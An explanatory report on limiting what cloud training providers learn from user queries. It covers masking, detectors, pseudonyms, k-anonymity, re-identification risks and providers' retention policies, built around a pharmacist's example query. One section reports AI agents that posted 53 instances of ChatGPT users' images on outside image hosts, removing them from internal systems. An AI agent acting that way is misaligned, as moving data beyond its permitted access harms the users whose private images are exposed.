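# Limiting what a cloud training service learns from user queries: desensitisation, differential privacy, locality-sensitive hashing and trusted execution environments

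## What does a training service see when queries are uploaded?

A cloud training service trains language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on text that others upload. Some organisations send it text deliberately, to have a model adapted to their own work. Other text comes from people who type questions into a chatbot whose maker later trains on what they typed. In both cases, the provider, which is the company that runs the service and its machines, can normally read the text. The client is whoever uploads the queries, either the person who wrote them or an organisation that holds its users' queries.

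Four kinds of protection can limit what the provider learns. Desensitisation removes, masks, replaces or generalises private details before the client shares the text. Differential privacy adds enough random noise that any outcome would be nearly as likely if any one person's data were left out. Locality-sensitive hashing turns text into short codes that similar texts are more likely to share than dissimilar ones, and the client uploads the codes instead of the text. A trusted execution environment is an area of a computer that the hardware seals off, so that training can run there without the machine's operator reading the data. Each protection reduces accuracy, slows the system or adds expense, and whether it is worthwhile depends on what an unprotected upload exposes.

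### An example query

Suppose someone types this into a chatbot:

> "I'm a night-shift pharmacist in Tromsø. Since starting lithium in March my hands shake. Should I tell my manager, Kari Nilsen?"

| Words | Kind of detail | What they give away |
|---|---|---|
| "Kari Nilsen" | Direct identifier (names a person by itself) | The manager's identity |
| "night-shift pharmacist", "Tromsø", "my manager" | Quasi-identifiers (identify someone only in combination) | A job, a city in northern Norway and a place on Nilsen's staff |
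| "lithium", "my hands shake" | Sensitive facts | A drug that doctors prescribe mainly for bipolar disorder, and a common side effect |
| "in March" | Quasi-identifier, and part of the sensitive fact | A start date that someone could match against a medical or pharmacy record |

The query does not include the pharmacist's own name. The only direct identifier is Nilsen's name, and Nilsen has no say in whether it is uploaded. It also helps identify the pharmacist, since Nilsen probably manages few night-shift pharmacists. Even without the name, the job and city would fit only a handful of people. Removing the sensitive facts creates a different problem, because the answer depends on them. If the word "lithium" were removed, the model could not answer that lithium often causes tremor.

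### How a model learns from queries

A language model consists of billions of numbers, its weights, which determine the text it produces. Fine-tuning continues a trained model's training on a smaller set of examples, usually prompts paired with the answers the client wants. Changing every weight takes a lot of computing resources, so many services use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the adapter consists of two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), and the model uses W + BA in place of W. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 8, the adapter holds 65,536 numbers, 1/256 of the 16.8 million in W.

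LoRA saves computation but doesn't hide the examples, since whoever trains the adapter needs them. A client could in principle train the adapter locally, but Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *PrivTune* that the client would normally need the full weights of the provider's model, and sharing those may violate the provider's ownership restrictions.

Providers also train on feedback. Users rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and the provider uses these ratings to make the model more likely to give the kinds of answers users liked.

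Training produces embeddings and gradients, which matter for privacy because both are computed from the client's text and retain traces of it. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent the meaning of a text, so two questions about lithium and tremor get similar lists. A gradient records, for each of the model's weights, how much the model's error on an example would rise or fall if that weight changed. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the error.

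### From the device to the trained model

The pharmacist's query can enter training in two ways. It may go directly from a phone to the chatbot's maker, or the pharmacist's employer may collect it with thousands of others and upload them as a fine-tuning file that pairs each query with an example answer.

Encryption protects the query from people who tap the network, but the provider decrypts it on arrival. The provider also receives information about the user and the device. For consumer services, OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists the account holder's name, contact details, date of birth and payment information, the device's IP address and identifiers, the date and time of each request, and a rough location. An account in the pharmacist's name therefore identifies the pharmacist however carefully the query is worded, and a run of questions sent at three in the morning from an IP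 address in Tromsø would support the detail about night shifts. On the employer's route, the provider sees the employer's account instead, but it still learns staff names or times if the uploaded file contains them.

The provider then stores the text and usually a log. OpenAI, which offers its models to other companies through an API, states that its abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts and responses, along with labels that automatic classifiers derive from them. These labels add information about the client that the client never wrote.

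Before training on consumer chats, the provider may remove personal information from them. OpenAI removes account details and then runs a version of its Privacy Filter, which strips out names, contact details and account numbers, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (2026). OpenAI (2025) describes the filter as a tool, built on its own language models, that detects and masks personal information in training data. This desensitisation reduces the personal information that reaches the training machines and the finished model, but it happens after the provider has received the original chats.

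During training, the provider's machines compute embeddings and gradients from the text and update the weights. After an ordinary upload, the provider learns little from these that it could not read directly in the text. They become important when the client tries to withhold the text, as in split learning. In this arrangement, as Liu and colleagues describe it, the device runs the model's first layers on a query x and sends only their output, h = f(x), to the provider, which runs the rest. The provider never receives the words, but an attacker can often reconstruct them from h, a technique called embedding inversion. Gradients can also leak a hidden query, because an attacker who sees its gradient can guess a text, compute the gradient it would produce, and adjust the guess until the two gradients match. Liu and colleagues note that even without recovering the text, an attacker can train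 a classifier to infer the writer's gender, location or political affiliation from the embeddings.

When training ends, the provider holds a record of the job and the new weights or adapter, which encode some information from every example. When people use the finished model, their queries follow the same path as the training data and end up in the same kinds of log.

### What the providers' own rules allow

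Providers treat consumer chats and business uploads very differently. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, OpenAI trains on conversations from personal accounts, both free and paid, by default. Users can opt out in the settings, but this covers only new conversations. Even after an opt-out, OpenAI may train on content from sessions in Daybreak, a programme that gives approved users access for sensitive security work. Ordinary users are more likely to encounter the exception for feedback. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can let OpenAI train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out.

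OpenAI keeps a ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it, then removes it from its systems within 30 days. The exceptions are chats that it must keep for security or legal reasons and chats that it has already de-identified and separated from the account. If the pharmacist's query has entered a training set in de-identified form, deleting the chat therefore does not remove it from that set. OpenAI allows authorised staff and outside contractors to open users' content for four purposes: to investigate abuse or security incidents, to give support, to handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models.

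Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, moved towards the same arrangement in 2025. It told existing users to choose a training setting by October 8 if they wanted to go on using Claude, and said it would keep data for five years if users allowed training (Anthropic, 2025). The five-year period also covers feedback, according to Anthropic's summary of policy changes. Previously, Anthropic trained on chats only if users had explicitly enabled the setting (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, found the same opt-out rule, with exceptions, in Anthropic's July 2026 policy. Anthropic removes deleted chats from its back-end storage within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. Google also stores Gemini conversations and trains on them, though users can limit this in settings,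 according to ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026).

For business customers the default is the reverse, and OpenAI does not train its general models on data sent through the API unless the customer opts in. (A fine-tuning job does train the customer's own model on the customer's file.) But OpenAI still stores the data. It keeps abuse-monitoring logs of fine-tuning jobs for up to 30 days, or longer where the law or a risk of harm requires it, and it keeps the jobs and uploaded files until the customer deletes them. Liu and colleagues write that OpenAI claims to delete user data within 30 days. Under the current rules, that is true of most of the logs but not of the training file.

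Zero Data Retention, the strictest setting on offer, does not cover fine-tuning jobs. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that, under this setting, the company discards an approved customer's prompts and answers after processing and gives its staff no access to them, apart from images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. Retention has increased elsewhere. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic (2026) has kept prompts and outputs of its Mythos-class models for 30 days, for safety work, on every platform that offers them.

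OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, even active customers will be unable to create new fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027, though their existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the base models. Clients who want a model trained on their own queries will then have to use other services, which have their own rules.

A client has little means of checking any of these promises. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, told ABC News that once companies use chats for training, outsiders do not really know what data they remove or how they clean it.

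### Who might look

Research on these protections usually assumes an honest-but-curious provider, which runs the agreed procedure correctly but tries to learn what it can from the data it sees. Liu and colleagues adopt this assumption and give the attacker full knowledge of the part of the model on the client's device, along with a copy of everything the device sends. The assumption fits a company with contracts and a reputation to protect. It is also convenient for designers, who can rely on the provider to run any protective step they give it.

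A malicious provider breaks the procedure. It might skip the noise it promised to add, keep files after confirming their deletion, or send the client's device a model altered to leak more information. A protection that depends on the provider's cooperation fails against it, but one the client applies before uploading may still work.

A rogue employee misuses access that the company granted for other reasons. OpenAI says it limits access to staff who need it and logs every access to user content, which are standard defences. These controls don't protect against a decision by the company itself. An outside thief gets whatever the provider is storing at the time, so deleting queries quickly helps a great deal against theft but hardly at all against a provider that reads queries as they arrive.

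A court order can override the provider's policy. OpenAI reserves the right to keep data a user has deleted for as long as a subpoena or similar duty requires, and to give personal data to authorities. One US court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs. Only queries that the provider does not hold or cannot decrypt are safe from such an order.

### Leakage to the provider and leakage from the model

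People often use "private training" for two separate goals: keeping the provider from learning what is in the upload, and keeping outsiders, who see only the trained model's answers, from working out what it trained on. A provider can add noise during training so that the finished model reveals almost nothing about the pharmacist, and still read every word of the query. If sealed hardware shuts the provider out of the training run, the resulting model may still reproduce the query in its answers to outsiders.

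Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hey, That's My Data!*, developed a way for outsiders such as copyright owners to test whether a provider had trained a model on their work, using only the model's answers. Their method fine-tunes the model on part of a text collection, then compares how it completes other passages from the collection before and after. The completions change more if the model had already been trained on the collection. They tried this on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. For books known to be in the training data, the chance of so large a difference arising by accident was about 6 in 100,000. For books known to be absent, it was 71 per cent, so the test gave no evidence that the model had been trained on them.

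The test poses a limited threat to the pharmacist. It requires having the candidate text in advance, and a lot of it (the experiments used 600 samples for fine-tuning alone), so it can confirm that a hospital's whole archive went into a model but would not reveal a single unknown query. It also requires a fine-tuning service, and OpenAI's is about to close. The cruder danger is that the model recites its training data. Xiong and colleagues note that a model given the opening of a training text will often reproduce the rest, so the prompt "I'm a night-shift pharmacist in Tromsø" might produce the rest of the pharmacist's query, including the mention of lithium.

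How much this matters depends on who can query the model. Anyone can query a consumer chatbot. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Is the data I upload for fine-tuning used by OpenAI?*, quotes the company's assurance that a fine-tuned model is available only to the customer who made it. In that case, the outsiders are the customer's own staff and users, who may include Kari Nilsen.

### An escape nobody planned: the 53 images

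Data that a provider holds can also leak without anyone snooping or stealing it. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that independently carry out tasks such as browsing and uploading files, had posted ChatGPT users' images on image-hosting sites under links that were not publicly listed. Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode* that OpenAI had found 53 instances. It was unclear whether this meant 53 images or 53 users, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026).

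The images came from ChatGPT users who had not opted out of training, and the agents sent them out of OpenAI's internal training and testing systems. The agents had access to them because OpenAI uses anonymised user data for part of its training, according to a Reuters report carried in The Jerusalem Post, *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*. The images were therefore among the data OpenAI could train on, but it is not known whether any model had already trained on them. OpenAI also declined to say when the agents had posted the images or whether they showed real people.

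Constantin reported that OpenAI had most of the images taken down and said it could not link them back to user accounts. Its cleaning process is meant to remove that link, which presumably also means that OpenAI cannot tell the people concerned. But removing the link does not change what is in a picture. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that data might still contain personal details after the cleaning, and could leak while a model is working. The opt-out switch would probably have made a difference for these users, since it keeps new conversations out of the training data unless the user rates an answer or is working in a Daybreak session.

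## How are private details removed from queries, and what does training lose?

OpenAI's filter runs only after the chats arrive, so a client that wants to limit what the provider learns has to remove private details on its own device or servers. Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) observe in *SoK*, a survey of data minimisation in machine learning, that a defence against an untrusted collector often also works against anyone who gets the data later. A defence applied later requires trusting everyone who handles the data before that point.

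Desensitisation software detects private details and then replaces them. Any detail it misses goes to the provider unchanged, so a better replacement method cannot make up for poor detection.

### Detecting private details

The simplest detectors match patterns, such as the @ in an email address or the eleven digits of a Norwegian identity number. They are fast but miss details that depend on context, as *A Comparative Study of Light-weight Language Models for PII Masking* (2025) notes. In the pharmacist's query, they would find at most "March", and only if they had a list of months.

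A named-entity recogniser is a model trained to label each word as part of a person's name, a place, a date or another fixed category, or none of these. It would probably catch "Kari Nilsen", "Tromsø" and "March". It would leave "night-shift pharmacist" and "lithium", which are ordinary words outside its categories. In *Anti-adversarial Learning*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran Microsoft's detection tool, Presidio, on a sentence about a 39-year-old driver in Toronto. Presidio replaced the age and the city but left the job.

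A language model can follow a written instruction, such as "mark anything about health or work", so it can also catch the pharmacist's job, drug and symptom. *PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model small enough to run on the user's device with a detector that combines patterns and a recogniser. In family-relationship puzzles, where names appear in unusual positions, the pattern-based detector left 39.4 per cent of the names in the text and the language model left none. The pattern-based detector did better on school maths problems, where it left 9.7 per cent of the numbers and the language model left 13.4 per cent. A client could run both and mask whatever either one flags, but it would then mask more text needlessly.

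### Why a missed name matters more than a needless mask

Precision is the share of flagged details that are private, and recall is the share of private details that the detector flags. Researchers often combine the two in a single score, F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.

F1 gives needless masks and missed details equal weight, which makes it a poor measure of privacy protection. Yuan and colleagues argue that a needless mask removes some utility that the client can recover, while a missed detail is a privacy violation that nobody can undo. A detector with 99 per cent precision and 90 per cent recall has the same F1, about 94 per cent, as one with 90 per cent precision and 99 per cent recall. On a file containing 10,000 names, the first would let 1,000 through to the provider and the second 100.

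A name is harder to remove completely when it is repeated. If a detector catches each mention with 95 per cent probability, and its misses are independent, it catches all five mentions in a conversation only 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵). One missed mention may also reveal whom the placeholder stands for in the rest of the conversation.

Published scores depend heavily on the dataset. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemPrivacy*, tested detectors on two sets of chats. They generated the first, MemPrivacy-Bench, in Chinese and English and filled it with private details. Such details are about as sparse in the second, PersonaMem-v2, as in real conversations. Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Surprise Masking*, used PIIBench, which covers 82 types of personal information. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (2026) covers discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a collection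 of US hospital records. The scoring rules differ, so the figures below (in per cent) are comparable only within a dataset.

| Dataset | Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemPrivacy-Bench | OpenAI Privacy Filter | 40.0 | 34.3 | 35.5 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 65.4 | 78.1 | 69.0 |
| | MemPrivacy (4 billion parameters) | 86.9 | 87.2 | 86.0 |
| PersonaMem-v2 | OpenAI Privacy Filter | 85.8 | 85.8 | 85.3 |
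| | GPT-5.2 | 87.7 | 89.5 | 88.1 |
| | MemPrivacy (4 billion parameters) | 94.5 | 95.1 | 94.5 |
| PIIBench | OpenAI Privacy Filter, as released | – | – | 32.5 |
| | OpenAI Privacy Filter, tuned threshold | – | – | 51.3 |
| | DeBERTa, fine-tuned | – | – | 78.5 |
| MIMIC-III | BERT, fine-tuned on 2,000 summaries | 99.8 | 99.9 | – |
| | Qwen-3B, fine-tuned on 2,000 summaries | 97 | 96 | – |

The Privacy Filter in the table is OpenAI's public release, and the version OpenAI runs internally may do better. The public version's score on MemPrivacy-Bench is low partly because the benchmark also gives credit for identifying the right category and sensitivity level. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the filter's eight fixed categories and its weakness on Chinese chats. Their own detector also had an advantage on this benchmark because they trained it on another part of the same dataset.

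The hospital scores are the highest, but those detectors had trained on summaries from the same collection. A detector can also score well and still miss important private details. *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification* reports an F1 of 96.7 per cent for Mistral 7B, a small language model, on 3,000 emergency-department notes. Counted note by note, recall was 93.3 per cent for all private details and about 99 per cent for names. Four notes still contained a name, and one of those names was a patient's.

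### What replaces the details

The table shows the query after each kind of replacement, assuming the software has detected "Kari Nilsen", "Tromsø" and "March". Generalisation and rewriting also make the job and the drug less specific, which usually requires a language model.

| Replacement | The query afterwards | What the provider still sees |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "I'm a night-shift pharmacist in. Since starting lithium in my hands shake. Should I tell my manager?" | Job, drug and symptom |
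| Partial masking | "I'm a night-shift pharmacist in Tr••••. Since starting lithium in Ma••• my hands shake. Should I tell my manager, Ka•• Ni••••?" | The same, plus enough letters to guess Tromsø and March |
| Typed placeholders | "I'm a night-shift pharmacist in CITY_1. Since starting lithium in DATE_1 my hands shake. Should I tell my manager, PERSON_1?" | Job, drug and symptom, and what kind of detail is missing |
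| Consistent pseudonyms | "I'm a night-shift pharmacist in Bergen. Since starting lithium in June my hands shake. Should I tell my manager, Ingrid Dahl?" | Job, drug and symptom, among false details |
| Generalisation | "I'm a health worker in Norway. Since starting a psychiatric medicine this year my hands shake. Should I tell my manager?" | A vaguer form of the whole story |
| Full rewriting | "Can a psychiatric medicine cause shaking hands, and should an employee tell a manager?" | The question, with little about the person |

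Typed placeholders and pseudonyms are reversible. The client's device keeps a table mapping PERSON_1 to Kari Nilsen and restores the name when an answer comes back.

Pseudonyms keep the text natural, and if the detector misses a real name, the provider cannot easily tell it from the invented ones. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) describes a pipeline that runs OpenAI's filter, groups all mentions of each person, and replaces them with one invented name. A small language model generates the names, addresses and dates, and a simpler generator produces phone numbers and emails. Detection takes about a second for 512 tokens (words or parts of words) on an ordinary processor.

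False values cause errors when the answer depends on them. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how much of a bank balance will remain after rent. If the device substitutes a false balance of $1,500 and a false rent of $980, the cloud model answers $520, which no lookup table can convert to the right figure. With placeholders, the model can only reply "subtract RENT from BALANCE", and the device does the subtraction.

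Of the methods in the table, full rewriting hides the most, but a small model on the user's device may do it badly. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, PAPILLON, an existing rewriting system, left more than 85 per cent of private details in the text it sent. Generalisation is safer but can remove details the answer needs. If "lithium" becomes "a psychiatric medicine", the model is less likely to suggest a blood test for the lithium level, which is sensible advice for someone whose hands have started to shake.

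Removing sensitive values from a query also tends to leave its purpose recognisable. When Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this to 100 tasks in *Ask Without Telling*, a cloud model still identified what the user was trying to do 93 to 99 per cent of the time. They cut this rate to nearly zero by replacing each task with a different one whose solution could be converted back into a solution to the original. For instance, sharing scarce medical supplies among hospitals became sharing computer chips among jobs. This works for getting an answer, but a client who wants a model trained on hospital problems can't send it chip problems instead.

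### Four recent systems

MemPrivacy, by Chen and colleagues, replaces private details with placeholders labelled by type and restores the originals on the user's device. It sorts information into four levels: ordinary preferences, which it never masks; identifying details; sensitive facts such as health and finances; and secrets such as passwords. The user chooses the lowest level to mask, and every level above it is masked too. This suits the pharmacist poorly because names are on a lower level than medical facts, so hiding Nilsen's name would also hide the lithium.

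Chen and colleagues tested it with three memory systems, which store facts from past chats for a cloud model to look up. Accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points when all details more sensitive than ordinary preferences were masked. The drop was 2.7 to 8.7 points with placeholders that did not show the type of detail, and 8 to 42 points with asterisks, which cannot be reversed. The largest detector took about half a second per message on PersonaMem-v2 and two seconds on MemPrivacy-Bench. It ran on a data-centre graphics card, so a phone would probably be slower.

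PAAC also uses typed placeholders. It is designed for agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, so the device has to mask new details as each step's results arrive. Users write their own list of what to hide. Yuan and colleagues tested it at four levels, from P0, which has no protection, to P3. At P1, the private details stay in records that the device never sends. P2 masks standard identifiers such as names, emails and dates, and P3 adds categories such as products and search results. Leakage is the share of listed details that still appeared word for word in the text sent to the cloud, so it doesn't count what a provider could infer from the remaining text. In retail customer-service tasks, accuracy was 89.8 per cent without protection. It fell to 69.3 per cent at P2, with 5.6 per cent leakage, and to 58.5 per cent at P3, with 16.2 per cent leakage. When the pattern-based detector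 masked the text instead, leakage at P3 was 51.5 per cent and the cloud model got only 28.4 per cent of the tasks right.

PromptObfus, by Li and colleagues, swaps words for others that should leave the task's result unchanged:

1. A recogniser masks names, places and organisations, and the software also masks a chosen share of the rarest words, which are more likely to identify someone.
2. A local language model proposes ten substitutes for each gap, and the software discards those too close in meaning to the original.
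3. A second local model, standing in for the cloud model, tries each remaining candidate on the task. The software keeps the one with the smallest gradient, on the assumption that it disturbs the task least.

Li and colleagues tried this on 400 invented counselling conversations. On the original text, the cloud model answered 96.9 per cent of questions correctly, and an attacker inferred the speaker's occupation 60 per cent of the time. On the lightest setting these figures fell to 96.0 and 46 per cent, and on the strongest to 90.5 and 17 per cent. The attacker never recovered the location on any setting. The strongest setting changed the description of the driver in Toronto to "one professional assistant in general". That may not matter when someone wants advice about their mood, but a model trained on many such sentences would learn their odd wording.

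The developers of these three systems tested them only on queries that a model had to answer. OpenJarvis comes closer to training. *Personal AI, On Personal Devices* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an assistant that runs on the user's own machine and can use a cloud model, the teacher, to improve itself. The teacher reads traces, which are records of past tasks, and proposes changes to the assistant's prompts, tools, settings or weights. Before a trace leaves the device, a scrubber redacts personal information, passwords and any patterns the user has added, such as the format of a medical record number. Users choose which kinds of trace the teacher may read, and by default the system withholds traces from sources marked as sensitive. To send nothing to the cloud, a user can choose a larger local model as the teacher.

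The teacher's provider sees scrubbed traces, but any training of the assistant's weights happens on the device. The teacher's changes raised average accuracy by 13 to 32 percentage points, depending on the local model. The experiments do not isolate how much accuracy is lost to scrubbing, and the description of the scrubber does not include its precision or recall.

### How training loses utility

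When a client only wants an answer, the device can replace the placeholders in it with the real details. Training has no such step, because the model adjusts its weights to predict the text it receives, including the placeholders.

Removing private details can harm training by breaking references within the text. Suppose the employer's fine-tuning file pairs the pharmacist's query with the answer "You could tell Kari that tremor is a common side effect." If the software replaces the name in the query but misses it in the answer, training teaches the model to produce a name that wasn't in its input, which encourages it to make things up. Deleting every name avoids this but makes a conversation about two colleagues hard to follow. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, found that models answered better when each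 person or place had its own placeholder than when one marker replaced them all. Telling the models that the text was anonymised made no difference.

The text may also lose facts that the task needs. *Redakto* (2026) shows a clinical note in which the software mistook "54-year-old" for a date, leaving a patient described as "a [DATE] female". A model trained on thousands of such notes could hardly learn how age affects a diagnosis. The size of the loss seems to depend on the task. Deußer and colleagues gave five models eleven tests with and without unique placeholders, restoring the real details before marking. Scores typically fell by less than 5 percentage points on science questions and everyday reasoning, but by 22 to 47 on questions about supplied documents. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, they stayed level or rose. These tests measured answering rather than training,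 but a training set that teaches about particular people and places would probably suffer in the same way.

Finally, a model trained on placeholders may learn to write them. If the client sends later queries through the same software, the device can usually replace PERSON_1 with the right name. Someone who queries the finished model directly will see the placeholder, because they don't have the table that matches it to a name. Pseudonyms avoid this problem. Leaving the placeholders out of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, might also avoid it, since the model would then read them without learning to produce them.

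### The measured gap between raw and desensitised training

The largest loss comes from an early study by Yeniterzi and colleagues, described in *End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models*. They trained detectors of personal information on original and on pseudonymised health records. When tested on unaltered text, the detectors had an F1 score of 86.2 per cent after training on the originals and 72.8 per cent after training on the pseudonymised records. The test was hard because the detectors had to recognise the details that pseudonymisation had changed.

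Other tasks are less affected. The same source reports that Lothritz and colleagues tried several kinds of replacement on eight general tasks and found only a small loss, which was smallest with pseudonyms. According to Deußer and colleagues, Vakili and colleagues got nearly identical results after pseudonymising the text used to train a Swedish clinical model.

All these studies used small models, mostly of the BERT type, which label text rather than write it, so they could not show whether a chatbot would start producing placeholders. Some tests are also too easy. *Anonymous-by-Construction* (2026) trains a model on sanitised conversations to predict how positive or negative the originals were, which depends little on names. *Redakto* trains its classifiers on original text and tests them on redacted text, so its results show the effect of redacting queries to a finished model, not the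 effect of redacting training data.

Tyagi and colleagues ran an experiment with a setup closer to a current chatbot. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on 11,250 synthetic chats about a programming library released after the model's training data ended. The model solved none of their test tasks before fine-tuning, so any later success came from the chats. Of these chats, 10,000 each contained one of 100 invented private values, such as a username or recovery code. They fine-tuned the model both with and without masking, which here meant leaving the chosen tokens out of the loss.

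Without masking, an attacker who knew the first three-quarters of a private value and had 128 attempts could recover the rest for 66 per cent of the values. When OpenAI's Privacy Filter chose which tokens to mask, an attacker could still extract nearly as many values. The model solved about as many tasks as it did without masking, partly because the filter improved privacy so little.

Tyagi and colleagues' own method, Surprise Masking, cut this to 2 per cent at its strongest setting while preserving performance on the coding tasks. It runs the text through a public language model that has never seen the private data, and for each short window of n tokens calculates the average surprise:

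L = −(1/n) Σ log p(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the public model assigns to each token given the preceding tokens. If L reaches a chosen threshold, the window is left out of training. A random recovery code scores high because it is hard to predict, while routine code scores low.

This protects the finished model from outsiders, but it hides nothing from the provider, who can still read the masked tokens because they stay in the text as context for later tokens. A client could use the same surprise scores to delete details before uploading, but this reached an F1 of only 28 to 29 per cent on PIIBench, below even the Privacy Filter.

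Training on pseudonymised text also leaves some private information in the weights. The medical models in *Leverage Unlearning to Sanitize LLMs* (2025) memorised indirect identifiers even though pseudonymisation had removed the direct ones from the training text. For the pharmacist, the indirect identifiers would include the job and the night shifts.

### Training data that serves only one task

A client may be willing to let a provider train one model but want to stop it from using the same data for anything else. For example, a client might want its photos used to train a model that recognises facial expressions, but not one that identifies the people in them. *Task-Oriented Training Data Privacy Protection for Cloud-based Model Training* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this with images.

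Their software adds noise to each image before upload. It optimises the noise to change how the image looks while disturbing the features a model learns from as little as possible. It also adjusts how the noise correlates with the training labels, which steers the model towards the authorised task and away from the private one. In their experiments, the protection blocked unauthorised training every time and lowered accuracy on the authorised task by about 1.8 per cent. On a similarity scale where identical images score 1, the altered images scored 0.028 against the originals.

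Text is harder to alter in this way because software can change a pixel's brightness slightly, but any change to a word such as "lithium" produces a misspelling or another word. PromptObfus is the nearest equivalent among the systems above, but its developers checked only that the chosen task still worked, not that other uses failed.

The protection may not last, either. Wang, Lu and colleagues showed in *BridgePure* that a limited leak can be enough to break related tools, which alter data so that unauthorised models cannot learn from it. If the provider already holds the altered files by then, the client cannot strengthen their protection.

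## Can people be identified after names and numbers are removed?

After typical masking, the pharmacist's query still contains the job, the drug and the symptom. Together, these details may fit only one person, even though none of them is a name. Anyone who identifies that person also learns about the lithium.

### How few people fit the query

Roughly 78,000 people live in Tromsø. The shares in this table are assumptions, there to show how quickly the number of candidates falls.

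| Detail | Assumed share | People who fit |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in Tromsø | – | 78,000 |
| Pharmacist | 1 in 1,000 | 78 |
| Works nights | 1 in 10 pharmacists | 8 |
| Takes lithium | 1 in 500 | 0.016 |

The person who wrote the query certainly fits the description, so identifying them depends on whether anyone else does. On these assumptions, the chance that any of the other seven night-shift pharmacists also takes lithium is about 1.4 per cent. Multiplying the shares treats the details as independent, which they may not be. For example, doctors often advise people with bipolar disorder to avoid night work, which would make the combination even rarer.

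Masking the town gives limited protection. If the provider knows only that the writer lives in Norway, which has about 5.6 million people, the same shares leave 560 night-shift pharmacists, of whom about one would take lithium.

Even when the details fit only one person, an attacker needs another source that connects some of them to names. A staff list might name the eight night workers, but it wouldn't show who takes lithium. A colleague who had noticed someone's hands shaking could pick the right person from the eight, and would then learn the cause of the shaking. The risk depends on what each reader already knows, which the client can't find out before uploading.

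### k-anonymity, and why free text rarely has it

The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that postcode, birth date and gender together single out 87 per cent of Americans, a result that Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, take as a starting point. Sweeney and Pierangela Samarati had by then proposed a remedy called k-anonymity. A set of records is k-anonymous if every record has the same quasi-identifiers as at least k − 1 others. If q(r) stands for the quasi-identifiers in record r, then for every r:

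number of records s with q(s) = q(r) ≥ k

To reach k = 5, a hospital might replace birth dates with decades and postcodes with regions until every combination occurs at least five times. Someone who knows a patient's age and region is then left with at least five candidates. If all of them have the same diagnosis, the attacker still learns it without knowing which record is the patient's.

The method suits tables, where the publisher can decide which columns are quasi-identifiers. In free text, almost any phrase can be a quasi-identifier. Twenty yes-or-no details allow about a million combinations, and if these were equally common, 99 per cent of the people in a file of 10,000 would have a unique combination. For the pharmacist's query to be 5-anonymous, four other people in the file would need the same job, shifts, town and drug. The client could instead generalise every query until each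 matched at least four others, but the queries would then contain little more than "a health worker asks about a side effect", and a model would learn little from them. A minimum group size is more practical for short hash codes, which many clients can share.

### Linking harmless queries

In August 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users for researchers. It had replaced each username with a number, but it used the same number for all of a person's searches. Two New York Times reporters, Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller, read the searches of user 4417749, who had looked for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, and for several people surnamed Arnold. They traced the searches to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow there, who confirmed that she had made them. AOL withdrew the file within days, but other people had already copied it.

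Thousands of people might have made any one of those searches, but the reporters could combine them because they shared a number. The pharmacist could be identified the same way if three queries arrived under one pseudonym: how to sleep when the sun never sets, how to check a prescription at four in the morning, and whether lithium makes hands shake.

Lermen and colleagues found that Reddit users were easier to identify across two profiles when they had mentioned more of the same films in both. They took 9,781 users who had posted in the site's main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones, split each user's posts into two profiles, and had language models try to match them. With 90 per cent of the proposed matches right, the models matched 3.1 per cent of users who had mentioned one film in both profiles, and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. A gap in time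 gives only partial protection. In another test, the researchers split users' comments into earlier and later halves a year apart and still matched a third of users, with 99 per cent of the proposed matches right.

This complicates the use of consistent placeholders, which preserve meaning within a conversation. If a client's software replaces Nilsen with the same placeholder in every conversation, the placeholder links those conversations. Choosing a new one for each conversation prevents this for someone who sees the text but not the account it came from, but the provider can still link everything sent from one account.

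### What language models can infer and find

Barbaro and Zeller had to read the searches and then find Arnold. Language models can now do both kinds of work cheaply. Staab, Vero and colleagues tested the first in *Beyond Memorization* (2024) by asking models to infer attributes such as location, age, occupation and income from the comments of 520 Reddit users. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time. In one example, a commuter mentions no place name that a filter could remove, but complains about waiting to make a hook turn, a driving manoeuvre associated with Melbourne.

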